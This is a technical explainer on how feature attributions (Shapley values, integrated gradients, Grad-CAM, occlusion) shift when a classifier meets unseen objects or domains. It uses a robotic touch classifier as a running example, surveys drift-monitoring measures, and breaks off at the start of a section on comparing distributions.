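# How feature attributions change when a classifier meets unseen objects or domains

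## Feature attributions, unseen objects and unseen domains

A classifier is a program that learns from examples labeled by people to assign an input to one of several classes. Suppose one tells metal from plastic by touch. A robot grasps an object, and its sensors measure how fast heat flows out of the warmed fingertip and how much the object weighs. These two measurements are the classifier's features, the quantities from which it computes a score for "metal". The engineers trained it on only a few objects, and the metal ones (a saucepan, a steel flask) happened to be heavy and the plastic ones light. Heat flow depends on the material, while weight depends just as much on the object's size and contents. But either feature gives the right answer on the training objects, so the classifier could have learned to rely on either or both.

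To find out which features a robot's classifier uses, an engineer can compute a feature attribution, a number for each feature that expresses how much it contributed to one prediction. These numbers often change when the robot picks up objects it never touched in training. Engineers and researchers commonly take such a change, called an attribution shift, as a sign that the classifier had relied on something peculiar to its training objects. How reliable this sign is depends partly on how the attribution is defined and partly on what is new about the data.

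### Attribution for one prediction

A classifier assigns a score $f(x)$ to an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features. An attribution for that input is a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature. Importance over a dataset is instead a single number per feature for the whole collection of inputs. One way to compute it is to pool the attributions for single predictions, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes. Another is loss-based importance, which measures how much the classifier's errors increase when it loses a feature's information, and therefore requires the correct labels. Attributions and dataset importance can disagree, since an object's weight might hardly matter on average but still decide how the classifier labels one very light aluminium can.

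**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP framework on them, with features in the place of players. Let $v(S)$ be the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $N$ be the set of all features. Then

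$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ joins the features already known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With two features there are only two orders, so the formula for the touch classifier shrinks to

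$$\phi_{\text{heat}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\{\text{heat}\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{\text{heat, weight}\}) - v(\{\text{weight}\})\big].$$

Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, which is called the efficiency property. The average is over a reference distribution, which supplies the values for features treated as absent.

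Two common ways of filling in an absent feature can give different attributions for the same classifier. The interventional version draws the missing values from the reference data regardless of the known ones, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree only when the features are independent, and in the training objects heat flow and weight are strongly dependent. Suppose a classifier ignores weight completely. The interventional version gives weight an attribution of zero, but the conditional version gives it half the difference $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{weight}] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, because knowing that an object is heavy raises the expected score. An engineer checking whether the classifier relies on weight would want the interventional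 version. The objection to it, which Sarpong and Commey trace to Aas, Jullum and Løland, is that it queries the classifier on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a saucepan's weight with a plastic cup's heat flow.

**Integrated gradients** suit classifiers with a smooth score, such as neural networks. The obvious first idea is to take the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature, at the input itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example of why this fails: a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole score. Their remedy is to pick a baseline input $x'$, for images usually an all-black picture, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from there to $x$:

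$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the integral. Exact Shapley values need up to $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is infeasible beyond about 20 features.

The choice of baseline can affect attributions as much as the classifier does. Sarpong and Commey work through the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients give each feature ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, they give the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, at the point $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients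 attribute the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between those answers "somewhat subjective".

**Grad-CAM** is a method for convolutional networks, image classifiers that scan a picture with many learned filters. Each filter $k$ in the last such layer produces a coarse grid of activations $A^k$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the score $y^c$ for class $c$ over the grid's $Z$ cells, and then add the grids together:

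$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe), and software stretches it over the picture as a heatmap. Sarpong and Commey note that the values do not sum to the prediction. One can compare where two maps are bright, but a given brightness does not correspond to a definite share of the score.

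**Occlusion** is the simplest of the four. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The attribution of a patch $p$ is the resulting drop,

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced}).$$

Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps look very similar to occlusion maps but take far less computation. Occlusion removes a patch while everything else stays in place, which is only one of the many comparisons that a Shapley value averages. It can therefore miss features that duplicate each other. If heat flow and weight are each enough for the touch classifier to make its prediction, hiding either one changes little, so both appear unimportant.

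### What can be new about new data

"New data" often refers to any of three situations. The robot may grasp the training saucepan again, which produces a new recording of a known object. It may grasp a metal jug that was not in the training data, which is an unseen object of a known class. Or the conditions may differ, because the objects are in a cold warehouse or another robot grasps them. Such a set of conditions is a domain, which in other fields might be a hospital, a camera or a type of text.

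Erickson, Chernova and Kemp (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Haptic Material Recognition for Robots using Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured how much accuracy can differ between the first two situations. Their robot touched 72 household objects (twelve for each of six materials) 100 times each and recorded force, heat transfer and vibration. The classifier was 96.2% accurate when the test touches came from objects that also appeared in training. When they trained it on 71 objects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every object, accuracy averaged 75.1%.

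The gap can be much smaller. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TouchFormer*, trained a newer network on sound, force and acceleration from 193 surface materials in eight classes. It reached 95.19% on familiar surfaces and 94.38% on unknown ones. The task was probably easier because these were samples of surfaces. Erickson and colleagues had most trouble with the odd shapes of whole objects, such as a strongly curved bowl on which the heat sensor could slip.

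Conditions can also change while the objects stay the same. In *SemanticFeels* (2026), a robot hand turned objects between its fingers and classified their material from touch sensors in the fingertips. For metal, accuracy was 74% at the ring finger but 32% at the thumb, because the turning motion gave the thumb sensor too little information about texture. More often, a new domain also includes new objects, and then one cannot tell which change lowered performance. For example, *RETRO* (2025), which presents a method for learning from touch, tests on three datasets from outside the training domain, with test objects chosen to be distinct from the training objects.

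Statisticians classify such changes by what happens to the relation between inputs and labels. Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation stays the same. If the robot moves from a kitchen to an office, it may meet fewer heavy things, but an object with a given heat flow and weight is as likely to be metal as before. Under **concept shift**, the relation changes. If the robot unloads a dishwasher where everything is about as warm as its fingertip, hardly any heat flows into a steel fork, so a reading that indicated plastic in the kitchen can now come from metal. The distribution of readings changes here too, and real shifts often combine both kinds.

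Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, use the first term more narrowly, for changes in how features vary together that changes in single features do not fully explain. They call attribution shift "explanation shift". They also point out that attributions may not reflect a rise in errors. The attributions above depend on the classifier and the inputs but not on the true labels, so if the relation between inputs and labels changes while the inputs keep their distribution, the classifier may be wrong far more often with no change in its attributions.

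### Spurious and object-specific cues

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in training for a reason that fails elsewhere. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, repeat the well-known example of a classifier that may mistake a cow in a desert for a camel because most of its training pictures of cows show grassy fields. An object-specific cue is a spurious cue that identifies individual training objects, and so their labels, but does not carry over to other objects of the same class. The frying pan, for example, was the only Teflon-coated object in Erickson and colleagues' collection. A classifier that learned to recognise the feel of Teflon could label every touch of that pan correctly without learning anything about metal.

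The same problem occurs in medical data, with people in place of objects. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) deals with diagnostic classifiers whose developers split the data at random by recording, so that each person's recordings fall into both the training and the test set. The classifier can then succeed by recognising the person, which is easier than recognising the disease, and this inflates the test accuracy, a problem called identity confounding. A gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar subjects may have another cause, though, because the paper reports an objection that a model too simple to capture the differences between people could produce the same gap. The drop from 96.2% to 75.1% on household objects is open to a similar doubt. Object-specific cues would explain it, but the sensor slipping on bowls would also explain at least part of it.

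Whether a cue is spurious also depends on where the classifier will work. Heat flow, for example, is physically linked to material. Ho (2017), in *Material recognition based on thermal cues*, explains that how cold a surface feels depends on the material's contact coefficient, the square root of the product of its thermal conductivity and heat capacity. Aluminium's coefficient is about forty times that of acrylic, a common plastic. *Bioinspired ionic thermoreceptors with anisotropic architecture for thermotactile perception in robots* describes an artificial skin that produced a distinct signal for each of nine common materials, but with the skin at 309 kelvin and the room at 298. Heat doesn't flow between a finger and an object at the same temperature, which is why Osawa, Kase and colleagues (2021), in *Material Classification Using Active Temperature Controllable Robotic Gripper*, built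 a gripper that controls its own temperature. Even with a warm finger, the cue depends somewhat on the object, since a block of aluminium draws off more heat than a sheet of foil.

Weight can be a good cue for telling metal from plastic. *Cold and heavy*, a study of how people grip warm and cold objects, points out that metal is generally heavier than plastic as well as colder to the touch. On a line that sorts solid blocks of one size, weight would separate the two materials very well. It fails in a kitchen, where the robot will eventually lift a full plastic water jug. We therefore can't judge a classifier by a large attribution for weight without knowing which objects it will encounter.

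Suppose an engineer computes attributions on the training objects and again on a shelf of new ones, and the share attributed to weight changes. The classifier is the same function as before, but the new objects have different weights, and the engineer may also have used a different reference distribution. The attribution method could also be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no experimental test that could separate a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. Bacha and George stress that even a correct attribution does not show where in the training data the classifier picked up the feature. The change could mean that the classifier had relied on the weights of a few particular objects, or only that the new objects have different weights.

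## Why attributions change when the classifier does not

Besides new objects and a new reference distribution, an attribution shift can have a third source: someone may have retrained the classifier between the two measurements. A linear classifier is the easiest place to see the three apart, because each one enters its attributions through a separate symbol. Such a classifier multiplies every feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

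$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j .$$

Suppose the features are independent, and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ in the reference distribution. While feature $j$ is absent, it adds $w_j\mu_j$ to the expected score. Once it is known, it adds $w_j x_j$. The difference is the same whichever features came earlier, so averaging over all orders changes nothing, and the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j).$$

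*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that the interventional version gives this formula even when the features are correlated. New objects change $x_j$, a new reference changes $\mu_j$, and retraining changes $w_j$. Because the attribution is a single number, a reader cannot tell from it which of the three has changed.

### A worked example

In this example, the touch classifier computes its score as 2·heat + 3·weight and labels an object "metal" when the score is positive. Both features are standardized, so 0 is the average over the training objects and 1 is one standard deviation above it. All the objects in the table are metal.

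| Case | Object (heat, weight) | Reference mean | Heat's contribution | Weight's contribution | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Steel flask from training (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 5 | metal |
| b | Unseen aluminium can (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 | −3 | −1 | plastic |
| c | Unseen metal jug (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | metal |
| d | The can again, in a new domain | (0, −1) | 2 | 0 | −1 | plastic |

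The classifier gets the can wrong because the can is light. An engineer who looks only at the sizes of the contributions will see no difference between the can and the flask, because weight accounts for 3 of 5 units, or 60%, in both cases. Only the sign shows that weight counted towards "metal" for the flask and against it for the can. Many summaries of attributions take absolute values first, which would hide this error.

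The jug shows the opposite problem. Weight's share falls from 60% to zero, although the classifier still uses weight as well as heat. The coefficient is still 3, so filling the jug with water would raise its score by 3 for every unit of added weight, just as it would for the flask. The contribution is zero because the jug happens to weigh as much as the average training object. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend this behaviour in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, arguing that a feature at its mean adds nothing to the difference between the output and the average output, which is what the attributions are supposed to divide up. That seems right to me as a definition of contribution, but it makes the attribution a poor measure of reliance, by which I mean how strongly the score would respond if the feature changed.

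A nonlinear classifier can even respond to weight differently for different kinds of objects. A decision tree might use weight only for objects that draw off heat quickly. Attributions for a shelf of such objects could then reveal a rule that the classifier already contained but that rarely applied to the training objects.

In case d, the can is on a recycling line for light packaging, where the average weight is −1, and the engineer uses the packaging as the reference. Weight's contribution falls to zero, although the score is still −1 and the answer is still wrong. This is arithmetically correct, because the average score on this line is −3, the can's score is 2 higher, and the whole difference comes from heat. But the engineer wanted to know why the classifier called a can plastic, and the explanation now omits the reason, the can's low weight, because everything else on the line is light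 too.

Averages over a whole dataset behave the same way. If the engineer keeps the training reference, the average attribution of feature $j$ on new data is $w_j$ times the change in that feature's mean. If the engineer uses each dataset as its own reference, every feature's average attribution is zero in both datasets, however far apart the datasets are.

Mougan and colleagues, who train a second classifier to tell old attributions from new ones, construct a related case. Their model adds two features. In the original data, one is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, and in the new data they swap ranges. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but the attributions, computed with zero as the reference, also swap ranges. If each dataset had been its own reference, both features would have had attributions between −½ and ½ before and after the swap, and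 the attributions would have shown no shift.

### Choosing the reference distribution

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* describes a Shapley value loosely as the average effect of setting a feature to its actual value, and then asks what the average is over. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give a precise version of the answer. If $\phi_i(x; r)$ is the attribution relative to a single reference input $r$, then the interventional attribution relative to a distribution $D$ is the average

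$$\phi_i(x; D) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\big[\phi_i(x; r)\big].$$

Each attribution compares an input with other inputs, and Merrick and Taly want people to choose those other inputs deliberately. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare it with the essays that got an A− rather than with every essay handed in.

They tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. It had given one high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Relative to all applicants, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Relative to accepted applicants only, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts remained the largest factor, at 0.10 relative to all applicants and 0.11 relative to accepted ones. An engineer could compare the aluminium can with the steel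 flask in the same way. Heat then contributes 0 and weight −6, so weight explains the entire gap between the object the classifier got right and the one it got wrong.

A badly chosen reference can also give a large attribution to an ordinary feature value. Merrick and Taly examined a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, and explained its low prediction for one well-educated person. Capital gains contributed −0.03 when the reference was the real data, but −0.79 when the reference spread every feature evenly over its range. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data, but nearly all the imaginary people in the evenly spread reference had some.

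Averaging over references can also hide a feature's influence. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210. Yet it had the largest attribution of any feature relative to more than 60% of the individual references. Some of those attributions were positive and others negative, so they cancelled in the average. Keeping the signs exposed the error on the can, but when attributions are averaged, their spread matters too.

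Researchers disagree somewhat about which data should serve as the reference. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice between the training data and the full dataset matters less than whether the reference has shifted substantially from the training distribution. This is sensible advice for comparing familiar and new objects, because with a fixed training reference only the objects vary. Merrick and Taly's approach is better suited to explaining a particular mistake. Either way, readers need to know which reference was used, and Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist because published attributions often leave such choices unstated.

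To save time, some programs replace the reference data with a few cluster centres, which can change the attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this changes the quantity being estimated, rather than just adding noise to the estimate of the original Shapley value. An engineer who compares two datasets but summarises only one this way has changed the reference without meaning to.

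### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Many papers call the interventional version "marginal". It differs from the conditional version when features are correlated, as they are in most real data. Only the conditional version can then give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the classifier ignores.

Janzing and colleagues show how large that credit can be, using two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal. The model outputs the first and ignores the second, so its average output is ½. For the input (1, 1), under the conditional version, learning only the second feature raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because the first must then also be 1. Learning it after the first adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the ignored feature ¼, the same credit as the feature the model uses. The interventional version gives ½ to the first feature and 0 to the second.

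They argue for the interventional version by distinguishing an object's properties from the numbers a program receives. A saucepan's heat flow and weight may be related, but the program just reads two numbers, and one can change either without changing the other. To find out how an input affects the output, one should therefore set that input and let the rest vary as they usually do. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features, on the grounds that it treats correlation as causation.

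Features that a model ignores can receive credit even when the model is very simple. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version of Shapley values gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. The paper also found a problem that matters for sensor readings. If no two patients share an exact value for any feature, knowing one feature is enough to identify a patient. The first feature in the order then gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Nearby values can be treated as equal, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

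The conditional version can also produce an attribution shift when nothing has changed except a correlation. Mougan and colleagues make the point with a linear model and normally distributed features, and the touch classifier can supply the numbers. Take the can at (1, −1), with both means at 0. If heat and weight are uncorrelated in the reference, the conditional attributions are 2 and −3, as in the table. Now use a reference in which their correlation is 0.8, with the same means and spreads. Heat alone now suggests a heavy object, so it raises the expected score to 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. Weight alone suggests low heat flow and lowers the expected score to −3 − 2 × 0.8 = −4.6. Averaging over the two orders gives

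$$\phi_{\text{heat}} = \tfrac12(4.4 - 0) + \tfrac12\big(-1 - (-4.6)\big) = 4, \qquad \phi_{\text{weight}} = \tfrac12(-4.6 - 0) + \tfrac12(-1 - 4.4) = -5.$$

The can, the classifier and its score have not changed, but both attributions have grown by 2 in size. The interventional attributions stay at 2 and −3, as they do for models that add up separate effects. If a model multiplies heat by weight, its average score depends on the correlation between them, so the interventional attributions change too.

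Chen and colleagues think neither version is right for every purpose. They call the interventional one "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data", and they compared the two on two tasks. In the first, they ranked the features of loan applicants by attribution and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is expected, because for a linear model the interventional attribution is the change that this procedure causes. In the second, more informative test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model, and found that the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the conditional version gives some of the credit to the others.

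The conditional version can be useful because it credits features the model ignores. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and the conditional version still credited body mass index because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. Someone worried about a sensitive feature that developers left out might want this warning.

The interventional version still tests the classifier on combinations of features absent from the data, which is the main objection to it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that this can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. But some of those combinations are interesting when the classifier meets unseen objects. The aluminium can, for example, draws off heat like metal and weighs as little as plastic, which no training object did. The same paper notes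 that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use the interventional version by default but also offer another. Two engineers with different settings could therefore report different attributions for the same model and object.

### When someone has retrained the model

Retraining changes the coefficients, so a changed attribution can reflect a real change in what the classifier relies on. This is easily confused with the effect of new objects. Suppose the engineers add light metal objects to the training data, keep the old reference, and get a new score of 4·heat + 1·weight. Weight contributed 3 to the flask's score under the old classifier and contributes −1 to the can's under the new one, a change of −4. Switching objects first and classifiers second splits this into −6 for the object and +2 for retraining. In the other order, each accounts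 for −2. Because the amount attributed to retraining depends on the order, the engineers would do better to run both classifiers on the same objects.

*Delta-Audit* (2025) compares versions of a model to see how reliance shifts between features. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) makes this kind of comparison during training. After each pass through the training data, it ranks the words of a fixed set of texts by attribution and computes one minus the rank correlation with the previous pass. A high value means the attributions are still shifting among the words.

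In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) studied what happens when people reuse part of a trained network. They made images of two digits side by side, taken from MNIST (handwritten digits) or SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and trained a network to name the left digit. They then froze everything except the output layer, which turns internal features into an answer, and retrained that layer to name the right digit. They also controlled the correlation between the two labels, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always matching).

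Mohamud and Brink computed integrated gradients with a black baseline for 1,000 images from each dataset and averaged the attributions over each half of the image. At a correlation of 0, the original convolutional network made almost no use of the right half. The retrained network made some use of it but still relied heavily on the left half, which carried no information about the correct answer. At a correlation of 1, the original network used both halves, most clearly when the right-hand digit came from MNIST. The baseline stayed the same, so it can't explain the difference between the original and retrained networks. However, the networks had different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining on a single task.

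Attributions to a useless region may not always reflect a learned spurious cue. In a further experiment by Mohamud and Brink, a fully connected network, which has no built-in sense of position, used the right half even at a correlation of 0. When they set the initial weights on that half to zero, the network made little use of it, and accuracy on pairs of MNIST digits rose from 97.76% to 98.13%. The earlier reliance apparently came from the random initial weights.

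A model can also change which information it relies on while still answering correctly. In *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026) trained models to answer questions about images on eight tasks in turn, from science questions to charts and scanned documents. After each task, they returned to the earlier ones, hid one source of information at a time, such as the picture, the text recognised in it or the parts of a chart, and measured how much worse the model predicted the correct answer. This is loss-based importance applied to single questions. They divided each source's importance by the total to get its share, then compared the shares before and after further training.

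A pilot study counted a group of test questions as showing hidden drift if accuracy fell by at most two percentage points but the absolute changes in the attribution shares added up to at least 0.20. Ordinary further training lowered accuracy by 2.72 points on average. Also training the model to imitate its own earlier outputs reduced this drop to 1.57 points, but raised the proportion of groups with hidden drift from 14.4% to 66.3%. Part of that increase follows from the definition, because a group can count only if its accuracy stays within the two-point limit, and imitation keeps more groups within it.

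The main experiment avoids this by including only groups that had kept their accuracy. With imitation, 64.7% of these groups showed hidden drift, under a somewhat different measure of reliance. Among questions that the model answered correctly both before and after learning new tasks, the most important source changed in 35.9%. Some of these changes may be small, because a move from 51% to 49% is enough to put another source first. But a training method that also penalised changes in reliance reduced that share to 14.6%, so most of the switching was avoidable.

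An earlier model's explanation can still be useful after retraining. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) altered the features that an earlier model's explanation ranked highest in the input to a later, retrained model. The later model's score changed by a similar amount in every time period, between 0.0270 and 0.0303. Altering the top features from the later model's own explanation changed the score by about 25 to 30% more. The old explanation was therefore somewhat out of date from the start, but did not get steadily worse as the data drifted further.

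## Comparing attributions between familiar and new data

An engineer usually has to judge a classifier on new data before anyone has labeled it. Suppose the robot has picked up two hundred new objects and nobody has checked which ones are metal. The engineer doesn't know the error rate but can still compute attributions, because they require only the classifier, the inputs and a reference distribution. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, places this kind of check after new data arrives and before predictions reach users, when they can still be withheld.

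The engineer then has two tables of attributions, one for familiar objects and one for new ones, with a row for each object and a column for each feature. Some methods reduce each column to an average or a rank, and others compare the full tables. This section keeps the classifier and the reference distribution fixed unless stated otherwise, since changing either would also change the attributions.

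### Averages and rankings

The simplest measure is the difference between the average attributions. For feature $i$,

$$\Delta\phi_i = \bar\phi_i^{\,\text{new}} - \bar\phi_i^{\,\text{familiar}}.$$

*DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) applies this to models that forecast daily sales in Walmart stores. Four other tests check for drift (a change in the data over time), and when at least three detect it, the system compares the average attributions to find the cause. Alam and colleagues interpret a large positive difference as a sign that the feature is driving up the error. But the attributions add up to the forecast minus a constant and contain no information about the error. A positive difference only means that the feature now pushes forecasts higher, which is an improvement if they used to be too low.

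Contributions can also cancel out in an average. If half of the robot's new objects are two standard deviations heavier than the average training object and half are two standard deviations lighter, weight adds 6 to some scores and subtracts 6 from others, so its average contribution is zero, as it was in training. Averaging absolute values would reveal this change, but again would not distinguish the light can from the heavy flask. The main advantage of both averages is that they are in the units of the score, so the engineer can see whether a shift is large enough to change many answers.

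Many monitoring tools keep only the order of the features, usually by average absolute attribution. Spearman's rank correlation compares two such orders. If feature $i$ has rank $r_i$ on familiar data and $r'_i$ on new data, and there are $d$ features with no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The touch classifier has two features, so no other values are possible, and the correlation indicates only whether the same feature still comes first.

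Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*. Their models used at most two features to predict how strongly a gene-silencing experiment affected each RNA transcript. They note that rank correlation is undefined with one feature and reflects only the order of the features with two. Yet they report a "moderate" correlation between two time points, which a single pair of two-feature rankings cannot produce. The two features were a transcript's abundance and the percentile rank of that abundance, which carry nearly the same information, so it matters little which one a model ranks first.

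Another option is to compare only the top $k$ features. The Jaccard similarity of two lists $A$ and $B$ is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Jaccard similarity ignores order, so Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, also compute the share of the $k$ positions that hold the same feature in both lists. Both measures are coarse when $k$ is small. With $k = 3$, replacing one feature in a list lowers the Jaccard similarity from 1 to ½, with no possible values in between.

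**NDCG**, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, gives more weight to changes near the top of the ranking. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains how its monitoring service uses the score. Let $a(f)$ be the attribution of feature $f$ in the training data. Let $f_1, \dots, f_m$ be the features sorted by their training attributions, and $f'_1, \dots, f'_m$ the same features sorted by their attributions in live data. Then

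$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^m a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^m a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

If the order has not changed, the score is 1. The service raises an alert when it falls below 0.90.

In AWS's example, a college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. The order is reversed in live data, so the numerator of the NDCG is 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715. The denominator is 0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040, which gives an NDCG of 0.69. Even a complete reversal therefore scores more than two-thirds of the maximum. The live attributions affect the score only through their order, so class rank's live attribution of 0.70 gives the same result as any other value large enough to put it first.

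For a classifier with few features, a threshold of 0.90 can be too lenient. If heat and weight have the same spread on the training objects, the average sizes of their contributions have a ratio of 2 to 3. If heat then overtakes weight on the new objects, the NDCG is (2 + 3/1.585)/(3 + 2/1.585) = 0.91, so the only possible change in the ranking would not trigger an alert.

### Stable rankings on changed data

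Two studies from 2026 show how much can change while a ranking stays almost the same. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a model on loans issued from 2007 to 2016 to predict which borrowers would default, then compared its attributions for loans from 2017 and 2018. The rank correlation across the 18 features was 0.9959, which by Spearman's formula means that only two pairs of neighbouring features swapped places. The two top-ten lists shared nine features, so one of the swaps was between ranks 10 and 11.

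The inputs had changed considerably more. Tiwari measured this with the population stability index, which sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin, $p_i$ in one period and $q_i$ in the other:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The index is zero if the shares are equal. The index for credit utilization (the proportion of available revolving credit that borrowers were using) relative to the training years rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018. The index for the interest rate, which had the largest attributions in 2018, rose from 0.074 to 0.153.

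The stable ranking may not have been misleading, because the model ordered borrowers by risk about equally well in both years. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, was 0.709 in 2017 and 0.711 in 2018. But of the borrowers it flagged as likely to default, 35% did so in 2017 and only 26% in 2018, at least partly because defaults had become rarer overall. The ranking alone would not have revealed this drop. The comparison also could not reveal a shift between the training loans and those of 2017, because both years Tiwari compared came after training.

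Zafar and colleagues trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees, and compared their TreeSHAP rankings before and after adding noise to the test data. On a survey of consumer spending, Gaussian (bell-curve) noise left the top five features of both models in the same order. However, the noise apparently had little effect on the random forest's performance either, as its AUC only fell from 87.00% to 86.99%.

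Their results on a synthetic dataset are more worrying. Gaussian noise lowered the random forest's AUC from 94.7% to 84.6%, yet the top five features again kept the same order, and nine of the top ten stayed in the list. Another kind of noise, which multiplied each value by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and then shifted it, lowered the AUC only to 90.8%, but just six of the top ten features stayed in the list. An engineer who judged the damage by the change in ranking would have wrongly concluded that the second kind of noise was more harmful.

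Real changes over time also had mixed effects on attributions. Zafar and colleagues trained models on the spending survey for 2017 to 2019 and tested them on 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The random forest's AUC fell from 85.9% to 84.5%, and its top five features did not change. The boosted trees' AUC fell more, from 85.6% to 82.9%. Their top three features were still the same, but only one kept its rank.

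Zafar and colleagues also altered age and race in a dataset about whether defendants reoffend. The random forest's false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flagged) rose from 38% to 70% in the group they call protected and from 10% to 36% in the group they call privileged. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change, and they conclude that the attributions remained stable while the harm grew.

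This is a good argument against monitoring only rankings, but the attributions themselves must have changed. With a fixed reference, each person's attributions add up to the score minus a constant, so if altered data pushed someone's score over the threshold, at least one of that person's attributions changed. This information was lost because the ranking kept only the order of the absolute values averaged over everyone.

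As a remedy, Zafar and colleagues combine the rankings with other checks, including a test for changes in the inputs and a small decision tree fitted to imitate the model. The combined system raised an alert in every experiment, but they did not test it on data without drift, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

### Comparing whole distributions

A test that uses the attributions themselves loses less information. For a single feature, let $F(t)$ be the share of familiar attributions that are at most $t$, and $G(t)$ the same share for the new ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between these two curves, and the Wasserstein distance uses the area between them:

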